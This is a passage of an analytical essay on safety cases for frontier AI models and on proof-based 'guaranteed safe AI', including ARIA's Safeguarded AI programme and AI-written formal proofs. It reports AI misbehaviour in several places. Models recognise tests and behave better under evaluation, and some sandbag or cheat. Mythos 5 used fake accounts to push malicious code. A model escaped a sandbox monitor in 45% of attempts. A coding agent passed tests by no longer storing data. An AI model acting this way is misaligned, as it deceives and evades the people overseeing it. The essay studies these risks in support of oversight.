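DeepMind's employee comparison rests on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counter-examples and found two clear ones:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated cost in Britain alone was $2 billion or more.
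- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital made a mistake in installing new code. The code sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

In both cases, somebody had access to a powerful system, the ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change, and nobody was hiding anything. A model with similar access might therefore cause severe harm without being unusually good at concealment.

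Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike outage strictly contradicts DeepMind's claim. One counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it would happen, because software companies make enormous numbers of changes without a disaster. DeepMind could make the weaker claim that ordinary oversight usually works, but it would then need evidence of how often oversight works for a model that might propose far more changes than any employee.

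The reviewers also pointed out differences from employees. AI systems work faster and can write more code than people have time to check, and many copies of one model can share the same fault. People may also check a model's work less carefully as they come to trust it. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

### What the failed tests support

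To weigh the test results, Barrett and colleagues asked of each one whether it was more to be expected if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave verdicts in words, because they considered numerical estimates too subjective:

| Claim about the model | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
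| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour in these tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

A model can fail a test of situational awareness for reasons other than lacking it, such as giving up too soon or using a tool badly. The eleven tests also overlapped, because nine of them required the model to realise that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted them as about three distinct tests.

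A hypothetical example shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails each test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 50% of the time. Each failure is then 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks situational awareness. Starting from even odds, eleven independent failures would raise the probability that the model lacks it to 99.9%, but three would raise it to only 87%.

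Even perfect tests would have supported the safety case for only a limited time. DeepMind intended its conclusion to cover immediate successors released within four months. Its argument depended on the models lacking situational awareness and the planning and creativity that stealth requires, but these abilities make an agent more useful, so the company was working to improve them.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The closest thing to a reply is in its original paper, which had already listed many of the same defeaters. Phuong and colleagues accepted there, for instance, that oversight of AI systems might be weaker than oversight of people, that their human comparison data were sparse, and that models might deliberately underperform, but they still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues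 objected that Phuong and colleagues had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic instead published a pilot sabotage risk report in October 2025. It concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, reached much the same conclusion in early 2026.

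Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence to support these conclusions. In the pilot, it argued that Claude Opus 4 probably had no consistent, dangerous goals and probably could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. It then considered particular routes to harm and the safeguards against each. DeepMind's argument, by contrast, was meant to hold even if the model had the worst possible aims.

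Using several kinds of evidence makes the conclusion less dependent on any one of them. If a new model becomes capable of sabotage, the evidence about its goals and the safeguards still gives the conclusion some support. But the conclusion no longer follows logically from a few stated premises, so a reader has to judge how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed both reports and agreed each time that the risk was very low. It worked more closely with the developer than Barrett's team had. In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, it also warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests.

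The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicate that by November 2026 Anthropic was presenting its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, mainly as changes since the previous one. This saves work, but small increases in accepted risk can accumulate. If the accepted risk rose by 20% with each of ten updates, it would end at about six times the original level, although a reader of any single update would see only a 20% increase.

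### When the model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presented evidence that people are losing several of their ways to monitor AI systems. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网.

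As with the faulty programs discussed earlier, a model that misbehaves in 5% of cases has only about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 test runs if it cannot tell them from real use. Suppose instead that it recognises 96% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. It can then misbehave in only 4% of runs, so its chance of passing all 100 is (1 − 0.04 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The model's ability to recognise tests therefore makes a clean result, which would otherwise be strong evidence, almost worthless.

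A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. To interpret a clean result, a safety case would therefore need to estimate how much the model's suspicion changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 offers little or no such estimate. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Neither figure shows whether the models behaved better or worse as a result.

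One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour considerably. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions also mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative.

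In a more serious incident, during an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated was the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

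When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour is easier to interpret than its good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that nobody real is involved. A developer who dismissed such results because the model had concluded it was in a simulation would have missed a warning about the real attack.

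In tests of ability, this problem takes the form of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. Inability arguments are especially vulnerable to it because they treat failure as evidence of safety. Tests of situational awareness are the most vulnerable, since a model with enough of that ability may recognise the test and have a reason to fail it. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's case offered no argument for ruling out sandbagging.

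Tests can also overstate a model's ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of ability, so a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. Developers also use models to help build the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems used to evaluate them. A misaligned model in that position could sabotage its own test.

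In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### The 2025 argument applied to later models

These findings also make DeepMind's second premise harder to defend for new models. According to 凤凰网's account of the AISI report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that the evaluator was reading that text. The model therefore seems to have at least some basic situational awareness, although DeepMind's definition also required the ability to use it.

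AISI also tested how well models evade a monitor that checks their actions but doesn't read their reasoning. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to limit what a model can reach), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. These results are still short of "top human-level" stealth, but DeepMind had chosen that threshold because it assumed oversight would be good.

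Reading a model's reasoning as well would help less than it used to. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, particularly when misbehaviour needs long reasoning or is hard to hide. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had expected.

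Google's assessments have become broader since 2025. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still includes tests for dangerous abilities, and adds an assessment of the model's alignment, a section on monitoring and control, and independent testing. It also lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risks, which at least gives reviewers something specific to challenge.

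### Arguing for a finished model

Even if a company had a perfect set of tests, specialists in conventional safety engineering would object to a safety case that began with them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) mostly justify a finished model at release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system.

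Feakins and colleagues compare safety cases for large language models with those for aircraft engines. People trust an engine because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm. Tests, such as firing birds into the engine before approving it, are only one part of the argument. They think no other safety-critical industry would accept a case based on the developer having looked for problems at the end and found none. They call the danger "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision somebody has already made, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

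For a language model, a safety case that began earlier might cover which dangerous material the developers removed from the training data, or how they changed the later stages of training after seeing signs of deception. It might also record that managers rejected a new architecture because it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues add that companies justify using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. A company that uses the term without the methods cannot claim that record, which is also less well documented than companies tend to assume.

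Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that advocates of safety cases for frontier AI had already addressed some of this. Clymer and colleagues focused their 2024 framework on release decisions, but noted that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly described work across a system's whole life. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues, at AISI, proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training, and asked whether current training methods encourage deception. Feakins and colleagues reply that these passages are short, and that dividing the case by stage hides how decisions at one stage affect the next.

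The engine comparison also supports the critics less than it appears to. An engineer who makes a fan blade thicker can calculate how much more force it will withstand, but a developer who removes documents from the training data has to train and test the model to find out what it can no longer do. Development decisions can therefore add to the evidence about a language model, but the tests that Feakins and colleagues want to supplement will still be the main way to learn whether those decisions worked.

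Still, the proposal to filter training data would produce a different kind of evidence. If developers removed all detailed instructions for making a nerve agent from the training data, a model's failure to explain the process would have a plausible cause besides sandbagging. The tests and the training records would support each other, as flight tests and design descriptions do when the FAA approves an aircraft.

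Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they lead people to form worse beliefs, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues take this as support for their own criticism, because a proper safety case would involve collecting evidence throughout development.

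But the two proposals would lead to different documents. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the argument for safety much earlier. Greenblatt objects to the arguing itself, much as Leveson warns that a person asked to show that a system is safe will find a way to do so. Starting earlier might make this problem worse, since developers would have spent years on their conclusion. Anthropic's reports come closer to what Greenblatt wants, because their stated purpose is to assess a risk and the assessed risk could in principle be high, though the people who write them still work for the company that wants to release the model.

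### Testing the person who decides

Somebody has to read whichever document a company produces and decide whether to accept it. Officials signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading it carefully. AI makes this easier to repeat, because companies release models quickly and can now use AI to write the documents. A good safety case used to be fair evidence that its authors understood the system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise, but a fluent one written by a language model is not evidence of that.

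*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) therefore proposes assessing the decision-maker's understanding as well as the document, and calls for two records.

The first, an "understanding basis", explains why the available account of the system is good enough for the decision. Whoever writes it has to show that the argument is consistent, rests on evidence and fits what outside experts believe, or else explain the disagreement. They also have to list the simplifications it relies on and defend each as true enough for the purpose. In DeepMind's case, an obvious one to list would be "The model is like an employee".

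The second record is the decision-maker's own claim to understand enough to make this decision, supported like any other claim in an assurance case. It covers the system in its setting, the argument for its safety, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker also records anything they do not understand, with a judgement of whether it matters, and any unease they cannot yet put into words.

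One could test whether people can predict the effects of a change, such as giving a coding agent access to a second network, by asking them which steps of the safety argument would fail. Someone who had read only the summary would probably struggle to answer.

The researchers tried the method on an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. They started from DeepMind's inability case because the company would need some assurance about the model it was buying. Working through the case led them to withdraw its inherited premise about human oversight. They then had to consider how quickly the company could act after detecting a problem, whether the model's abilities might grow while the safety case was still in force, and what to do about code already in robots the company had sold. They concluded that the method changed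 the design of the system as well as the paperwork.

They also applied it to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The stakes there are far higher and there is much less direct evidence, so they had to rely largely on theory instead of measurements of a system.

So far these are exercises by the people who designed the method. They have devised tests for decision-makers but not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether busy executives would take the tests seriously or whether those who passed would make better decisions.

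## Safeguarded AI: requiring proofs with what an AI system produces

The safety arguments about Gemini and Claude concern the models themselves. Another approach is to check what a model produces without explaining the model, and to use an output only after a simpler program has accepted a proof that it is safe. Necula and Lee did this for packet filters in 1996. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the idea to AI systems whose decisions affect the physical world.

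### World model, specification and verifier

In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification within the model, through a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

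Necula and Lee needed only a description of the processor, because their policy concerned memory addresses. A rule against causing blackouts concerns events outside the computer, so the verifier needs a description of the grid.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. A world model may be a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, a causal model that experts have fully audited, or a model proved to follow from the laws of physics. Verification ranges from casual testing at level 1 to a proof short enough for a person to read at level 10. The researchers want at least level 8, where testing covers the possibilities systematically and a formula gives the share still uncovered. They accept a proof that nobody can read, as long as people can understand the program that checks it.

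They also explain why they prefer modeling the world to interpreting the network. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so a model of the game may be easier to audit than a network that plays it. Whether this holds for other activities depends on whether they have anything like rules.

### Balancing an electricity grid

Grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) reports that Britain's operator spends over £3 billion a year on this, and keeps extra fossil-fuel plants ready partly because nobody knows exactly how close the grid is to failing. AI could reduce the need for these extra plants, but its mistakes could cause a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which caused at least eight deaths.

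The grid suits the proposal because operators already work to explicit limits. *Assured autonomy* (2025) lists several, including thermal and voltage limits on power lines and the requirement that the grid remain stable after any credible fault.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an AI system proposes every half hour which power stations should run and how much battery power to hold in reserve. The specification requires the grid's frequency, normally about 50 Hz, to stay above 49.5 Hz if any one station suddenly fails.

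The world model describes what happens after a failure. The remaining generators supply the missing power from the energy of their spinning parts, so they slow down and the frequency falls at

rate = 50 × missing power / (2 × stored energy).

The model also contains four assumptions: the largest station supplies 1.2 gigawatts, the frequency beforehand is at least 49.9 Hz, the batteries react within half a second, and they then replace the missing power steadily over two seconds.

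Suppose the proposed plan keeps 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy in the spinning generators. The frequency then falls at 0.25 Hz per second, losing 0.125 Hz before the batteries react. Over the next two seconds the shortfall shrinks to zero, so the frequency falls at half that rate on average and loses another 0.25 Hz. It reaches a minimum of 49.525 Hz, and the verifier accepts the plan. A smaller loss or a faster battery would make the minimum higher, so this one calculation covers every failure the model allows.

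A cheaper plan with 100 gigawatt-seconds would let the frequency fall to 49.45 Hz, so the verifier would reject it and the operator would use a backup plan. While an accepted plan is running, a monitor has to check that its assumptions still hold, for example that the batteries are charged.

Some risks have to be expressed as a probability instead of a yes or no. One method gives every state of the grid a danger score, from 0 for normal running to 1 for a blackout. If the average score after the next step is never higher than the current score, the chance of reaching a blackout is at most the starting score. Suppose a mild disturbance scores 0.01 and a serious one 0.1, and that at each step the grid has a 91% chance of improving by one stage under the controller and a 9% chance of worsening by one. The average next score is 0.009 from the mild state and about 0.099 from the serious one, and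 both are below the current scores. A mild disturbance therefore has at most a 1% chance of becoming a blackout before the grid recovers.

A neural network can learn such scores, and verifying them doesn't require knowing how it learned them. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) hopes to use certificates like this for neural controllers of power grids. Checking the inequality for two disturbed states is easy, but a real grid has a continuous range of states, and the verifier must prove that the inequality holds for all of them.

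The guarantee also depends on the model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a year of half-hour steps (n = 17,520), an ε of one in a million gives about 98%, and one in 100,000 gives about 84%. But engineers would have to justify ε. Starting from the flat prior used for failure-free testing, it would take about a million half hours without a model error, or 57 years, to bring the average estimate down to one in a million. They would therefore have to support the model's assumptions separately, for example by measuring how quickly the batteries respond.

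A more modest check is already possible. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a neural controller trained without regard to safety limits, and a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects any that would overload a power line. The shield is a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but because it looks only one step ahead, it could accept an action that leaves no safe choice afterwards.

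### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to build mathematical languages and proof checkers, train AI to write the models and proofs, and apply the results. The goal was for an AI system with these safeguards to outperform existing operations in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also hoped that success would persuade governments to cooperate in using the most powerful AI only behind such a "gatekeeper".

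ARIA funded many small theory teams. Its *Funded projects* lists Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford, which works on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe's at Birmingham, which studies certificates based on scores like those in the grid example. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 nine teams received funding for work on applications.

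The programme changed course later that year. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities that the machine-learning strand was meant to develop. ARIA cancelled that strand and moved its £18 million to the proof tools. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as grids and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser.

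Another reason for the change, according to Ammann, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient to attacks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) describes eight-week rounds of work, each ending with an independent team trying to break what the others have built.

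Work on physical systems is still preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Another, at Oxford, studies how to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists a learning method for large numbers of such devices and a demonstration that AI data centres could help to steady the grid's frequency, but mentions no proof for either. ARIA says it moved to cybersecurity because the need there was more urgent, so the change is not evidence that certified grid control is impossible, though it makes the programme less likely to show that such control works.

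### Software that arrives with its proof

For software, a precise description of the world is often available, because a program runs on a machine that people designed. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether language models could turn each of 12,504 formal specifications into a program with a proof that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, although the languages had different sets of problems. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

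Much larger examples followed in 2026:

- Ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says he wrote none of the code.
- A general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.
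- Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used AI to prove the correctness of cryptographic code already written for real use.
- Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries, done with the company Theorem, produced 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Anthropic says Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years.
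- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented the first published proof to cover a complete compiled Linux program of its kind from start to finish, including its copy of the standard C library.

The proofs about the 123 libraries are 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof, but they establish only particular security properties, whereas the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's specification describes. Length measures how much reasoning a machine can produce, not how much anyone has learned about the software. Machines have made remarkable progress in producing long proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task that people had expected to take years.

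### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

The zlib theorem shows how much depends on the specification. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents the theorem as covering every compression level and every file smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. But a program that "compressed" each file by copying it unchanged would also satisfy it, even though the program would save no space and other zlib programs could not read its output. The real translation also passed zlib's test suite, which provides evidence about properties the theorem doesn't cover.

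A specification can also be true of every program. If somebody mistyped the size limit as "smaller than 0 bytes", no file would meet the condition, so an AI could write a program that destroyed all its data and still give a valid proof of the theorem, which the checker would accept.

Search makes both mistakes more dangerous because it selects whatever is easiest to prove. GenProg's empty list, for instance, is provably sorted. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed its tests, and a formal specification that left out storage would not have ruled this out either.

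An AI system may also prove something about a formal model that does not accurately represent the software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate an existing product into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it did not establish that the product was correct.

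Faults can also remain in the software that a verified program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how feeding random inputs to a verified version of zlib revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked.

Lean's proof checker, called its kernel, can itself be wrong. Klaus and colleagues say that AI output cannot compromise their results because the kernel checks every proof. In August 2026, however, de Moura published accounts of faults in the kernel, after AI agents had turned out to be very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a remedy that also relies on AI. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel and proved that it accepts only consistent mathematics. A Rust translation of that kernel,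 built with a different compiler, provides a second check, so a fault in one compiler is unlikely to affect both.

### Automated design

In 2020, Flint hoped that people could automate design well enough to compete with search. AI-written verified software partly achieves this, though indirectly. The language model was produced by search and comes with no argument for why it works, but it can write a program whose parts have to match the steps of a proof.

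Such a program meets Flint's accuracy condition for a helpful story better than most human work does, because the checker rejects false steps. It may not meet the other condition, simplicity, since no one can read 180 million lines. People can still read the theorems that describe each module, then use the module without looking inside. But proof checking doesn't select for convenient modules, so developers have to ask for them separately.

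Proofs can also improve the search. An agent can try a risky change to make a program faster and keep it only if the theorem still holds. ARIA expects AI companies to train models on such tasks, because a model that must prove a property for all inputs has fewer ways to cheat than one that must pass some tests. The remaining way to cheat is through the specification, so Ammann wants tools that show people its edge cases and hidden assumptions. If the same AI writes the program, the proof and the specification, somebody independent needs to examine the specification.

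The proof covers the program, not the agent that wrote it. An agent with internet access could do damage while working on a safe program, so its operators also have to ensure that only outputs the verifier has accepted leave its workspace.

### People, biology and the meaning of harm

Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. The label is fair for much of what Dalrymple and colleagues hope to cover, such as household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. The objection is that no model of people, living cells or an open computer network is accurate enough for a proof about the model to guarantee much about the real system.

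Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They suggest accounting for people by listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every one. Choosing the set is difficult. When the proofs about ACAS X allowed for a pilot doing the wrong thing for five seconds, a guaranteed escape took about 45 seconds. A car that had to allow for anyone on the pavement stepping out at any moment would have to crawl through a city. A smaller set would let the car drive normally, but sooner or later a pedestrian would do something outside it.

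They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But it wouldn't show that the models they need are possible, because an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof must cover every plan the verifier might accept. The attacker's model could also be as unreadable as any other neural network.

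Their most general reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions would have helped the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, but stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true.

Narrowing the task can make safety easier to prove. In biology, Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers could soon build DNA synthesisers that provably refuse to make certain pathogens. This requires a list of sequences and a way to compare them. They also propose an AI that would judge whether any given sequence could be used to cause harm. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, and even a perfect model of physics would not be enough without detailed knowledge of human cells.

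Harm is hard to specify even when the model is good. In the original plan, Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability of an AI controller harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For a power grid, doing nothing could cause a blackout. A careless controller could let the same blackout happen and still meet the limit, because the people harmed would have been harmed anyway. Engineers could instead compare the controller with today's operators, but they would have to estimate what those operators would have done.

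Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and that a system optimised for a measurable substitute may satisfy it while still causing harm. They recommend stating requirements for the whole system where possible. For a car, a collision is easier to define than correct recognition of every pedestrian.

The prospects therefore differ greatly from one property to another:

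| Property | What the world model must describe | Prospects in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decompressing a file returns the original | The programming language | Proved for zlib in Lean |
| One program cannot alter another's data without permission | The processor | Proved for seL4 in suitable configurations |
| An airliner can always escape a collision | Motion, and limits on the other aircraft | Proved under stated conditions |
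| A grid survives the loss of any one power station | Generators, lines and batteries | Feasible in simplified models, harder with a neural controller |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses listed sequences | The machine and the list | Within reach |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses anything that could cause disease | The effects of molecules on living things | Out of reach |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | People and what they do with the advice | Out of reach, with no agreed definition of harm |

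A company can therefore demand a proof when its language model writes a compression program, but not when the same model advises a patient.
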